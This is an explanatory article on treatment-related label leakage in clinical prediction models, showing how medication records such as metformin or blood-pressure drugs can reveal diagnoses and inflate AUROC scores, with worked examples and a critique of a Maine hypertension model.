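# Treatment-related leakage in clinical prediction: how medication records can reveal the diagnosis

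## Health records, prediction tasks and leakage

A patient arrives at an emergency department, and a model trained on past hospital records estimates a 97 per cent probability of diabetes. The medication list a nurse recorded ten minutes earlier includes metformin, a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for type 2 diabetes. The prediction is correct but adds nothing new, because another doctor diagnosed the diabetes years ago.

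Treatment-related leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches a prediction model through records of a treatment that clinicians gave because they knew of the condition or suspected it. These models use data from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's care. The EHR contains both measurements of the patient, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and clinician-initiated data, meaning orders, prescriptions and other entries that exist because a clinician decided something. These categories overlap. A glucose value is a measurement, but somebody had to order the test, and Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that many measurements are made because a clinician suspects an abnormal value. A prescription is more clearly clinician-initiated, since the entry directly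 records a clinician's decision.

### From record to prediction task

Researchers define a prediction task from EHR data by choosing which patients to include (the cohort), an index time, a feature window and a label. The index time is when the prediction is supposed to be made, such as on arrival at the emergency department or 24 hours after admission. The feature window is the period the model's inputs come from, and it normally ends at the index time. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and is scored against. When a model is used on a ward, one patient can have many index times, because a new laboratory result or a daily schedule may trigger a new prediction.

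For the patient on metformin, the index time is arrival, the feature window is everything in the record up to then, and the label might be a diabetes code among the billing diagnoses for the stay. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that coders typically assign diagnosis codes after discharge, for reimbursement, and that the codes do not show when the patient was diagnosed. So the label enters the record days after the index time even if the patient has known about the disease for ten years. The model is then identifying an old diagnosis while appearing to forecast a future event.

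Laboratory values can also reveal the diagnosis. Many of the classification studies in the systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* predict kidney disease from the same tests that doctors use to define it. This can be useful for sorting patients automatically, but a high score is not evidence that a model can predict the disease early.

The makers of a benchmark fix and publish the cohort, the index time, the window, the label and the division into training and test patients, so that a difference in score between two models comes from the models and not from the set-up. But any mistake in these choices affects every entrant. If the permitted inputs include a drug that reveals the label, the model that relies on that drug most may rank first.

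### What a medication entry records

"The patient was on metformin" can rest on quite different events, and the time attached to the entry means something different for each.

| Kind of record | Event behind it | What its time means |
|---|---|---|
| Home medication list | Staff ask the patient, on arrival, which drugs they take | When staff wrote the list; the patient may have begun the drug years before |
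| Order or prescription | A clinician decides on a drug | When the clinician entered the decision; sometimes only the date survives |
| Dispensing | A pharmacy or drug cabinet releases the drug | When the drug left the shelf, whether or not the patient took it |
| Administration | A nurse gives a dose | The planned, actual or recorded time of the dose, depending on the software |

Much of this research uses MIMIC, a free database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its documentation lists separate tables for orders, prescriptions, pharmacy records, dispensing cabinets and administrations. The list of drugs a patient takes at home also has its own table. According to MIMIC's *The medrecon table*, emergency staff ask arriving patients about their current drugs, and the table has nearly three million rows of answers. This step is called medicine reconciliation,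 a term that in many hospitals also covers comparing the list with the new orders. PhysioNet, which distributes the data, describes the list as the drugs the patient was taking before the emergency stay. The table has columns for the time of charting and the drug's name and class, but none for when the patient started the drug or why.

Albu and colleagues note that pharmacy orders often reach researchers with a date but no clock time. They suggest placing such orders at the end of the day or, less cautiously, at a typical hour such as noon. If the index time is 3 p.m., the noon convention puts that day's orders inside the feature window and the end-of-day convention keeps them out. If the doctor actually wrote an order at 5 p.m. because the patient was getting worse, the noon convention gives the model information from after the index time.

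Even a precise timestamp can be misleading. In one of Albu and colleagues' examples, a nurse finishes a bedside task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software stamps it 08:00, the planned hour. A model trained with an index time of 10:00 would receive an entry that did not yet exist. For this reason, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, recommend using storage time, when the entry reached the EHR. Clinicians also write down what they expect to do, so a note may reveal a decision before anyone formally carries it out, as *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) observes. Filtering the order table by time does not remove that information from the note.

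### How a leak shows up in the score

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model scores two patients with diabetes 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one patient with diabetes and one without, and the model ranks five of them correctly. It misranks only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

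The AUROC is calculated the same way wherever the scores come from. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 patients with diabetes take metformin, as do 2 of every 100 patients without it. A model that gives a score of 1 if metformin is on the medication list and 0 otherwise ranks 58.8 per cent of pairs correctly and ties on another 40.4 per cent. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.79, a respectable result for a model that uses no blood test.

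Models with worse leaks can score higher. In *bioLeak*, a paper on a software package for detecting leaks, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 patients whose recorded inputs were mostly noise. A model trained on those inputs reached an AUROC of 0.54, and adding one input calculated from the labels raised it to 0.92. Ramadan and colleagues found a similar effect in real records. They predicted death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from 422,534 MIMIC admissions, and their best model reached 0.976, higher than published models that used far more of the same database. The codes with the most weight included cardiac arrest, brain death and "encounter for palliative care". Of 92 well-cited MIMIC studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, although the database's documentation warns against it.

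### What counts as leakage

The most commonly cited definition of leakage comes from a data mining paper, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), in which Kaufman and colleagues describe it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Whether an input is legitimate depends on how the model will be used, so they have the modeller state the goal first. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) likewise ties leakage to the prediction time, the target population and the intended use.

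In practice, people often reduce this to a rule called "no time machine", which lets the model use only information that existed at the index time. The rule usefully excludes the discharge codes that Ramadan and colleagues studied. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on critical care, sets out a strict version for clinical notes, in which researchers verify that every input note was written before the index time. Albu and colleagues suggest testing a whole data pipeline by running it once over the complete admission and once step by step, as the data would have arrived, and checking that both runs produce the same inputs at each prediction.

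But metformin on the home list passes the test of availability at prediction time, because the list existed before the index time and staff would have it on the screen. This gap in the rule is easy to overlook, even when teaching the subject. UCSB Library's *Data leakage* defines leakage as the use of information unavailable at prediction time, but its example is a model of new hypertension that relied on blood-pressure drugs already in the record. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos first raised that flaw in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (2021). Davis and colleagues, in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023), argue that the rule needs more nuance, based on a prediction's cadence, perspective and applicability.

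Lasko and colleagues explain that data recorded before the label can still leak it. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors may start antibiotics before anyone formally records sepsis, and the antibiotics then reveal the label. They also count fever and a racing heart as leaks in the hours when sepsis is already obvious at the bedside but not yet in the record, because a model that predicts sepsis at that point is less useful. This extends leakage beyond signs of a doctor's judgment, since fever is a measurement and the only problem with the prediction is that it comes too late to help.

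Another approach defines leakage by causation rather than timing. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, counts an input as leaked if it derives from the target or lies causally downstream of it, and gives treatment decisions as one example. This definition covers metformin, but taken literally it also covers high blood glucose, which diabetes causes, and a diabetes model without glucose would be absurd. Korkmaz's wording is better because it refers to a billing code, procedure or medication that is "downstream of the diagnosis". Diabetes raises glucose whether or not a doctor has noticed the disease, whereas metformin usually appears in the record only after a doctor has noticed it.

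Even so, metformin can be a legitimate input in some settings. A model that picks out patients on metformin is worthless to a hospital that wants to find people with undiagnosed diabetes. But when a doctor is treating an unconscious patient with no medical history, metformin on a medication list is about the best evidence of diabetes available, and it would make no sense to hide it from the model. Label leakage therefore has to cover both inputs that the model would not have in real use and inputs that it would have but that make its prediction pointless. Good timestamps can establish whether the model would have an input, but whether the prediction is pointless depends on who is using it and what they already know.

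Leakage is harder to catch in large medical records. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that adding inputs raises the chance of including an illegitimate one and makes it difficult to check each of them. A hospital's drug table can easily contain thousands of names.

### Problems that resemble leakage

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the task's designers meant to test. A shortcut is not always leakage, because the cue may be available and even useful in practice. Lasko and colleagues mention models that detect which machine took a chest X-ray, and note that radiologists also want to know who ordered an X-ray and why.

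Confounding by indication is a problem in estimating what a drug does to patients, which is a different question from prediction. The indication is the condition for which doctors give the drug. Doctors tend to give insulin to people with more advanced diabetes, so a naive comparison can make insulin look like a cause of kidney failure. A model that only predicts kidney failure can use this association whether or not insulin is a cause.

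Train-test contamination is a fault in how researchers divide the data. Lasko and colleagues recount that the developers of CheXNet, a well-known X-ray model, originally split their dataset by image instead of by patient, which let information about the same people into both training and testing. But a clean split does not protect against a leaked input. Korkmaz kept each simulated patient entirely on one side of the split, and the AUROC still rose to 0.92.

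The phrase "treatment leakage" has another meaning in research that uses text to estimate the effects of treatments. Researchers who cannot measure a confounder, something that influences both the treatment and the outcome, may use documents such as health records as a stand-in. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, point out that this works only if the treatment has not influenced the text. When it has, they call the problem treatment leakage. In their simulation, the true effect was 5. Ignoring the confounder gave an estimate of −2.3, and adjusting for it with the leaky text gave a worse one, −7.0. Removing the paragraphs that the treatment had influenced brought the estimate to 3.5. This kind of leakage distorts the estimated effect of a treatment, whereas leakage in diagnosis inflates a model's score. The phrase is still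 used in research on treatment effects, for example in the title of *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (2026), where "uplift" means an intervention's effect on an outcome.

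## How a prescription comes to stand for a diagnosis

A model can often infer why a patient needs a drug, even though most prescriptions do not state the reason, because a drug enters the record only after the patient has sought help and a clinician has judged what is wrong. Each of these steps adds information, some of which reflects the clinician and the health system more than the disease.

### From symptom to record

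A patient may be tired and thirsty for months, but nothing enters his record until he sees somebody about it, so any prescription is a sign that he can get to a doctor and does. The doctor may treat a symptom before knowing the cause, for example with a painkiller or an antacid. Doctors also prescribe on suspicion. A breathless smoker may get an inhaler partly to see whether it helps, and a patient with suspected sepsis may get antibiotics. The drug is then in the record before the diagnosis is.

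In *Inferring Chronic Treatment Onset from ePrescription Data*, Poličar, Stanimirović and Zupan (2026) found that, across many diseases, the estimated start of regular treatment often came before the recorded diagnosis, and they warn that this can cause data leakage. They used 101 million outpatient prescriptions for 2.4 million people in Slovenia to estimate when each patient's prescriptions for a drug changed from occasional to regular. They modelled occasional prescribing as a Poisson process, in which a new prescription is equally likely on any day, and regular treatment with a Weibull distribution, which can describe refills at steady intervals. The estimated start is the point where switching from the Poisson to the Weibull model best fits the gaps between prescriptions. Slow record-keeping partly explains why the diagnoses appeared later. National e-prescribing covered nearly everyone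 as soon as it began in 2016, but the number of diagnosis entries rose from 350,000 that year to over 10 million by 2020, so a code dated 2019 may belong to a disease that the doctor had been treating since 2005.

Doctors usually order a test before diagnosing a disease they suspect, and whether they order it depends on more than the disease. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, measured this in 186,449 members of UK Biobank, a research cohort that tested participants' blood on enrolment whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Among those with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 19 per cent had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32 per cent for reduced kidney function and 62 per cent for anaemia. Of the diabetes-range participants whose GP had measured their blood sugar in the previous year, 99 per cent had a record of the disease, against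 39 per cent of the others. Some of that difference arises because doctors keep testing patients they already know to have diabetes.

An abnormal result does not always lead to a diagnosis either. When a GP's test first came back in the diabetes range, 81 per cent of participants with no existing record of diabetes got a diagnosis or a prescription within a year. After a first abnormal result for kidney function or anaemia, fewer than 40 per cent did. Within five years of enrolment, doctors had recognised 23 per cent of the mildest anaemias and 54 per cent of the most severe. They also recognised anaemia more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived, and severity did not explain the gap. Iron tablets on a medication list therefore suggest that the patient has anaemia, that it was probably severe enough for someone to treat, and that the patient had access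 to care.

The choice of drug also indicates the stage of the disease. In type 2 diabetes, doctors usually begin with metformin tablets, add a second drug when those no longer control the blood sugar, and often turn to insulin later. A model can therefore estimate how far the disease has advanced without glucose measurements. Dose and route also help show why a drug was prescribed. A small daily dose of aspirin is used to prevent heart attacks and strokes, while a larger one treats pain. Patients with stable heart failure can take furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid, as a tablet, but a doctor who orders it intravenously is usually treating a patient who has got worse. The time between prescriptions can also indicate whether a patient is on stable long-term treatment. Slovenian doctors can issue renewable prescriptions, mainly for such treatment, and Poličar, Stanimirović and Zupan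 found that these typically recur about once a year, compared with roughly every 100 days for ordinary ones.

The last step is recording, which captures drugs more reliably than diagnoses. Somebody must enter a prescription before the patient can collect the drug, and again at each renewal, but nothing comparable forces a doctor to write down a diagnosis. Halfon (2013) notes that physicians often under-report well-controlled diseases, which prescriptions may still reveal. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* (2022) compared the problem lists of emergency patients with heart failure against a full review of their charts. For the ten most common groups of conditions, the lists included between 28.6 per cent (obesity) and 80.8 per cent of cases, although the conditions listed were nearly always correct. When a problem list omits a patient's diabetes,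 a metformin prescription may be the only coded evidence of it.

### Measuring illness from pharmacy data

Researchers have deliberately used this link for more than thirty years. *Modified-Chronic Disease Score (M-CDS)* (Iommi, Rosa and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to 1992, when Von Korff and colleagues published the Chronic Disease Score. The score assigned drugs to 17 diseases, gave each disease a weight its makers had fixed in advance, and added up the weights to predict a patient's health outcomes. Clark and colleagues later extended it to 28 categories and estimated the weights by regression. The RxRisk model used the same idea to forecast costs, identifying chronic conditions from the pharmacy records of about 1.5 million members of American health plans (*Risk adjustment using automated ambulatory pharmacy data*). Prescription data are appealing partly because they are often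 available where diagnoses are missing, and are hard to manipulate (*A Review on Methods of Risk Adjustment*, 2016).

Iommi and colleagues updated the Chronic Disease Score for residents of Bologna aged 50 and over. They listed 33 conditions that they could link to particular drugs, and for each drug they required a minimum number of prescriptions over two years to exclude occasional users. They then used regression to select 18 conditions and weight them by how strongly they predicted death within a year. Cancer drugs received 10 points, drugs for psychosis 7 and diabetes drugs 3. The score reached an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.696 for the Charlson index, a standard score that the researchers calculated from hospital diagnoses. Combining the drugs with hospital diagnoses did no better than the drugs alone (0.762), so the drug records already contained most of the information in the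 hospital diagnoses that was useful for predicting death in this population.

These scores rely on experts to decide which drug belongs to which disease, but a model does not need their list. *A data-driven medication score predicts 10-year mortality among aging adults* (2020) built a score from pharmacy purchases without any assumptions about what the drugs were for, and the score predicted death about as well as a classic comorbidity index. A machine-learning model given a drug table and a set of labels can likewise learn from the drugs without being told what they treat. It can also use many drugs besides the obvious one for each disease. *Harmonizing UK primary care prescription records for research* (2026) tested 312 conditions against 239 groups of drugs in UK Biobank and found 23,352 statistically significant associations. Most were weak, with a median odds ratio of 1.10 (1 means no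 association), but a model can combine many weak clues.

Researchers also use drugs to define groups of patients. The Dutch study *Prescribing Antidepressants and Benzodiazepines in the Netherlands* (2010) covered 734,748 people and classed 11,128 of them as diabetic solely because they received diabetes drugs continuously. Jeong and colleagues counted prescriptions for glucose-lowering drugs, as well as diagnosis codes, as records of diabetes. This practice is common, but it creates a problem when the same drugs are also inputs to a model.

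A patient's medication list can reveal their diagnoses. *Representation of people with comorbidity and multimorbidity in clinical trials* (2019) identified 21 conditions among trial participants from their drug lists, because the medical histories were often redacted for confidentiality. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) guarded against the same inference when they tested whether a language model had memorised patients' sensitive diagnoses. Before giving the model a patient's medication list, they removed the drugs associated with the diagnosis being tested. Otherwise the model could have inferred the disease from the drugs without having memorised anything about the patient.

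### How well drugs identify disease

The largest direct test comes from British general practice. In *Validity of Using Prescription Medications to Classify Disease*, Schnier, Busby and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 25,000 patients for each year from 2004 to 2020, 425,000 in all, from 340 practices. For each patient, they picked a random date and looked at the three years after it. They checked whether the record held at least one prescription typical of each of 18 chronic conditions and whether it held at least one code for that condition, using the codes as the gold standard.

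Results varied widely, as the table shows for four conditions. COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease common in smokers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a diagnosis who had the drug, specificity is the share without the diagnosis who did not have the drug, and positive predictive value is the share of patients on the drug who had the diagnosis.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
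|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, any type | about 70% | above 99% | 94% |
| Dementia | 41.3% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| COPD | 93.4% | 85.7% | 21.0% |
| Heart failure | above 90% | below 90% | 8% |

(The sensitivity and specificity for diabetes follow from the published predictive value and prevalence.)

Diabetes drugs are close to proof of diabetes, though about three in ten patients with a diabetes code had no such prescription. Nearly everyone diagnosed with heart failure took a relevant drug, but so did a great many people without the diagnosis, and counting cases by prescriptions would have overestimated heart failure by a factor of 11. Diabetes is closer to the exception than the rule, since for most of the conditions, fewer than half of the patients on a typical drug had the diagnosis.

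These figures probably understate somewhat how reliably a prescription indicates dementia. A GP may have coded dementia before the three-year window and only continued prescribing during it, in which case the patient would count as a false alarm. When Schnier and colleagues accepted a dementia code from any earlier time, the predictive value rose from 85.3 to 94.0 per cent. They also had no link to hospital records, so a hospital diagnosis that never reached the GP's file would count as an error.

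One way to check a diagnosis inferred from a prescription is to ask the patient's doctor. Poissant, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list*, had a committee pick 241 drugs that each mainly treat one problem. Software inferred the problem from the drug and asked the patient's doctor, one of 121 GPs in Quebec, whether it was right. Of the inferences they judged, doctors accepted 98 per cent for hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) and 96 per cent for type 2 diabetes, but only 64 per cent for pain and 60 per cent for open-angle glaucoma. Some drugs were therefore poor markers of a diagnosis, even though experts had selected them for having one main use.

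### What one drug does to the probability

A worked example shows why a good marker matters so much to a model. The figures are illustrative. Of 10,000 emergency patients, 1,000 have diabetes, and 600 of those take metformin. Of the 9,000 without diabetes, 45 take it. That is 60 per cent against 0.5 per cent, so metformin is 120 times as common among patients with diabetes. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and it converts the odds before seeing the drug into the odds after:

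odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1/9) × 120 ≈ 13.3

Odds of 13.3 to 1 are a probability of 93 per cent. This matches the patient counts, since 600 of the 645 patients on metformin have diabetes. Finding metformin on a patient's medication list therefore raises the probability of diabetes from 10 to 93 per cent. Its absence lowers the probability only to 4.3 per cent, since 400 of the 9,355 patients who do not take metformin have diabetes.

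With ties counted as half, the AUROC of a single yes/no input is simply the mean of its sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*:

AUROC = *sc* + ½[*s*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*c*] = (*s* + *c*)/2 = (0.60 + 0.995)/2 ≈ 0.80

The AUROC is a poor guide to how conclusively a drug indicates a diagnosis. If 2 per cent of patients without diabetes took metformin instead of 0.5 per cent, the probability of diabetes given the drug would drop from 93 to 77 per cent, but the AUROC would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79.

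The British figures show the same pattern in real patients. By this formula, COPD drugs alone have an AUROC of 0.90 and dementia drugs only 0.71, although a patient on a COPD drug probably does not have COPD and a patient on a dementia drug almost certainly has dementia. The likelihood ratios are about 6.5 for COPD and roughly 200 for dementia. About two in five patients with dementia take a dementia drug, which makes their diagnosis almost certain, but the drugs do not help identify the other three. A dementia model whose AUROC rises only a little when medications are added may therefore still be inferring the diagnosis from the drug list for a large minority of these patients.

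### Where the inference fails

Many drugs have several uses. Doctors also prescribe anti-epileptic drugs for nerve pain and to prevent migraine, and Schnier and colleagues found that only 13 per cent of patients on them had an epilepsy code. Related diseases also share drugs. Half of the patients on asthma drugs lacked an asthma code, but merging asthma and COPD into one category improved the match between prescriptions and diagnosis codes, because many inhalers treat both. The study's code list, in Schnier's 2025 supplement, used insulin as the marker for type 1 diabetes. People with advanced type 2 diabetes also take insulin, which is probably why the prevalence of type 1 estimated from prescriptions was more than five times too high.

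Off-label prescribing, or use for a purpose the regulator has not approved, further widens the range of conditions a drug may be treating. For instance, doctors give metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. A drug may also have uses that are not on the researcher's list. In *Cumulative dispensing of high oral corticosteroid doses for treating asthma in Australia* (2020), researchers had to infer asthma largely from dispensing patterns, and they acknowledge that doctors also prescribe inhaled steroids for conditions such as chronic cough.

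Some patients take a drug to prevent a disease they do not have. Doctors using the Quebec software had to enter a reason for each electronic prescription, and Poissant and colleagues counted "prevention" 2,296 times among the confirmed reasons, more often than insomnia or pain. A patient may take a statin after a heart attack or to prevent a first one, and the drug name alone does not show which.

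Some patients have a disease but take no drug for it. A person who controls diabetes by diet, for example, is missing from a drug-based index, as *Health status of individuals referred to first-line intervention* (2021) points out. *A head-to-head comparison of the validity and predictive ability for health outcomes* (Platen, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) compared a later version of RxRisk, which ties drugs to 46 conditions, with GPs' diagnoses in 221 older Germans who had dementia or had done badly on a screening test for it. Diagnoses identified 147 people with dementia, while drugs identified 63. For kidney disease the counts were 39 and 1. For heart failure, drugs identified more people than diagnoses did (116 and 20). Only diabetes and chronic airway disease showed acceptable agreement, and even for diabetes, where the totals were nearly equal (58 and 56), only 42 people were on both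 lists.

When a model is meant to find undiagnosed people, its performance on them matters most. Jeong and colleagues trained models to select people for testing, using records that included prescriptions and doctor visits, and then tried the models on participants with no recorded diagnosis. Models trained on recorded diagnoses learn the features of diagnosed patients, and they found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with disease-range blood values than models trained on the study's own blood tests.

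Finally, medication lists go out of date and have gaps. A home list may include a drug that the patient stopped taking last spring and omit one that they buy without a prescription. To guard against stray entries, researchers require a drug to appear more than once. *Agreement between self-reported morbidity and pharmacy claims data for prescribed medications* (2020), for example, counted donepezil as evidence of dementia only after two consecutive dispensings. When Poličar and colleagues instead took the first prescription with a "chronic" label as the start of a disease, the method dated many cases of COVID-19 to 2016, before the disease existed. Their own method, which requires at least six prescriptions, largely avoided this error, but it detected only 1.5 million disease onsets, compared with 3.1 million, and would miss a patient in the first month of treatment.

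### Why the cue changes between places and years

All of these exceptions depend on local habit. Two hospitals whose patients are equally ill can differ in how soon doctors treat, which drug they try first, what else they prescribe it for and how carefully they keep the medication list. Suppose the metformin model moves to a hospital where diabetes is just as common, but 40 per cent of patients with diabetes take the drug and 2 per cent of the others do. The likelihood ratio falls from 120 to 20. A patient on metformin there has a 69 per cent chance of diabetes, but the model still predicts 93 per cent. The AUROC of the drug alone drops from 0.80 to 0.69.

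Harm from a change in prevalence is harder to notice, and a hospital that checked only the AUROC would miss it. If prescribing stays the same but only 2 per cent of patients have diabetes, the AUROC remains 0.80, but the probability of diabetes given metformin falls to 71 per cent.

Schnier and colleagues found that the predictive value of dementia drugs rose from 67 per cent in 2004 to 2009 to 93 per cent in 2016 to 2020. They found no general trend across conditions, and they point to changes in coding systems and in the scheme that paid GPs for meeting quality targets, so part of the rise may reflect how doctors recorded dementia rather than how they treated it. Either change would make a model trained on those records less reliable. The predictive value of COPD drugs ranged from 0.3 per cent in the youngest patients to 34 per cent in those over 70. COPD was 5.3 times as common in white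 patients as in others when measured by diagnosis codes, but only 1.6 times as common when measured by prescriptions. A model that relied on prescriptions would therefore understate a real difference between the groups, or at least a difference in who gets the diagnosis.

New drugs and new uses make old associations between drugs and diagnoses obsolete. Iommi and colleagues rebuilt the Chronic Disease Score because its drug lists predated three decades of treatments. Regulators approved semaglutide first for type 2 diabetes and some years later for obesity. A model trained in between would have learned to treat it as a sign of diabetes, and would now be wrong about many people who take it to lose weight.

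A model that relies on medication cues will not necessarily fail in a new setting. Iommi and colleagues developed their score in Bologna and then applied it to the neighbouring area of Imola, where its AUROC was 0.768, slightly higher than the 0.761 in Bologna. But Imola is an easy test, because the two areas belong to the same regional health service and use the same list of reimbursed drugs. The score also predicted death, which does not depend on whether a doctor has recorded a diagnosis. The British study measured how the meaning of a prescription varies, but did not train a model to see how much accuracy it would lose. The case that medication cues transfer badly therefore rests on good evidence that their meaning varies, and on calculations of how this would affect a model that assumes their meaning is fixed.

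## Predicting a disease that is already being treated

To predict who will develop a disease, researchers need patients who do not have it yet. A case is incident if the disease begins after the index time, and prevalent if the patient already has the disease at that time, even if no one has recorded it. Health records rarely show when a disease began, so researchers usually use the date of the first diagnosis code. They remove everyone with a code before the index time and count anyone who first gets one afterwards as a new case.

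A woman may have taken amlodipine for high blood pressure for six years without her doctor ever entering a diagnosis code. Because she has no code at the index time, she stays in the study. When a new doctor enters the code a few months later, the study counts her as a new case, and the model learns that people on blood-pressure drugs tend to develop high blood pressure. Every entry has the right date, so a check for information from the future would find nothing wrong.

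### A hypertension model built on blood-pressure drugs

In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (2018), Ye, Fu and colleagues used records covering almost 95 per cent of Maine's population to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension (high blood pressure) in the coming year. They trained their model on 823,627 people, using records from 2013 to predict diagnoses in 2014, and tested it on 680,810 people a year later. The test AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier hypertension models. The model went into use in the state.

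Ye and colleagues removed people with an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, but not people who were taking drugs for it. The final model had 169 inputs, including 98 prescriptions and only six laboratory tests. They also used psychiatric drugs as proxies for diagnoses of depression, anxiety and schizophrenia, because privacy rules hid mental health diagnoses in Maine's data.

The article's discussion of what drove the predictions concentrated on age, chronic disease, mental illness and social conditions. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues checked the ranking of inputs in an appendix and found that five of the top six were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. They argued that the model might be identifying people who already had hypertension but had no record of it, and that a doctor could do the same from any one of those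 drugs. They asked for a new AUROC with the leak removed. According to the journal's page, they submitted their *Letter to the Editor* in May 2018 and it appeared in February 2021, with a notice that the article's corresponding author had not responded to an invitation to reply.

The letter showed that the model relied on blood-pressure drugs, but not how much of the 0.870 came from them. The model was not retrained, and the only leak measured was in a different task, predicting admission to intensive care. Some figures in the original article suggest that many of the "new" cases were people who already had hypertension. The dataset covered visits from January 2013 onwards, so the search for an earlier diagnosis apparently went back only one year for the training group and two for the test group. Of the 41,329 people the model placed at very high risk, 51 per cent received a diagnosis within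 the year and 21 per cent within the first three months. If their chance of a diagnosis had been constant all year, about 16 per cent would have received one in those three months. People who already had hypertension and were given a diagnosis code at their next appointment would produce this early surge, but so would a group in which some people were at much higher risk than others.

The wide range of ages explains part of the high score, independently of any leakage. In the test group, 59 per cent of people were under 35, and a model can easily rank them at lower risk than older people. Among people aged 65 and over, the AUROC was only 0.744. Earlier models may well have been tested on a narrower range of ages, so comparing the overall score with their 0.71 to 0.81 is unfair even without leakage from medication records.

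Ye and colleagues acknowledged that some people with hypertension might have no record of it, but they treated this as a reason the study might underestimate how common hypertension is. Missing records also affect the AUROC, because the people without a record can become the easiest cases to predict.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They sort leakage into poor separation of training and test data, illegitimate inputs, and test data that do not represent the population the claim is about. Their example of an illegitimate input is the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict hypertension. They object that the model would not have this information about a new patient, and that if it did, the prediction would be trivial. The first objection does not fit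 the Maine case very well, because the prescriptions were recorded before the year being predicted, and a model in use would have them too. The second is much stronger. The case also fits their category of unrepresentative test data, since the claim was about people without hypertension and the test group included people who were probably being treated for it.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide illegitimate inputs, because judging them takes knowledge of the particular problem. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues similarly say that no statistical method can detect this kind of leak, and that researchers have to work out how each input relates to the outcome over time. Researchers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a drug treats hypertension or raises the risk of it.

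### How treated patients raise the score

The size of the leak depends on how many treated patients lack a code, which varies a great deal. *Performance Scores in General Practice* found 8,511 patients on drugs for hypertension in a sample of 21,690, and 1,832 of them had no hypertension code. Only 1,088 of the 8,511 had another reason to take the drug, such as angina or heart failure, so at least 744 of the uncoded patients had no other reason. A researcher who excluded only patients with a hypertension code would count the remaining 13,419 as free of the disease, though 14 per cent of them were already on a blood-pressure drug.

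The gap was wider in Hong Kong's public primary care, where *Health services research in the public healthcare system in Hong Kong* found that only 61 per cent of patients on blood-pressure drugs had any relevant disease code. The others were similar in age and sex to patients with a code for uncomplicated hypertension, which suggests that most of them had it too. By contrast, *Agreement in All-in-One Dataset between Diagnosis and Prescribed Medication* found that over 95 per cent of people prescribed blood-pressure drugs in a Japanese database had a diagnosis of hypertension. But only about 28 per cent of those prescribed drugs for abnormal blood fats had a diagnosis of that condition. The database could therefore be fairly safe for a hypertension model but quite unsafe for a cholesterol model.

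To see how these patients affect the AUROC, it helps to calculate it one positive case at a time. For each positive case, find the share of negative cases that the model scores lower, counting ties as half. The AUROC is the average of these shares. If a fraction *p* of the positive cases are already on treatment, then

AUROC = *p* × (average for treated cases) + (1 − *p*) × (average for truly new cases)

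Take an invented example in which 40 per cent of the positive cases are already treated and the model ranks them above 99 per cent of negatives, while it ranks the truly new cases above only 70 per cent:

AUROC = 0.40 × 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.82

A reader would see 0.82 and think the model was good at predicting new disease, when its AUROC for new disease is 0.70.

The formula can also be used to calculate the AUROC for the truly new cases from the overall AUROC. The share of treated people among Maine's new cases is unknown, so the table gives the result for different shares, using an overall AUROC of 0.870 and again assuming that the treated cases average 0.99.

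| Share of positive cases already treated (assumed) | Implied AUROC for truly new cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.69 |

A leak affecting a fifth of the cases would be a minor problem, but one affecting three-fifths would mean the model is worse than the older ones it was supposed to beat.

The effect on a clinic can be much worse than the effect on the AUROC. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 people will receive a hypertension code within a year, and 40 of those 100 are already on a blood-pressure drug. Another 18 people take the drug but will not receive a code. If the model gives everyone on the drug the same top score, the 40 treated cases average 0.99, as in the example above. A clinic with room for 58 appointments would then invite the 58 people on the drug. Forty of them would receive a code, an apparently excellent hit rate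 of 69 per cent, but the clinic would not have found anyone with untreated hypertension.

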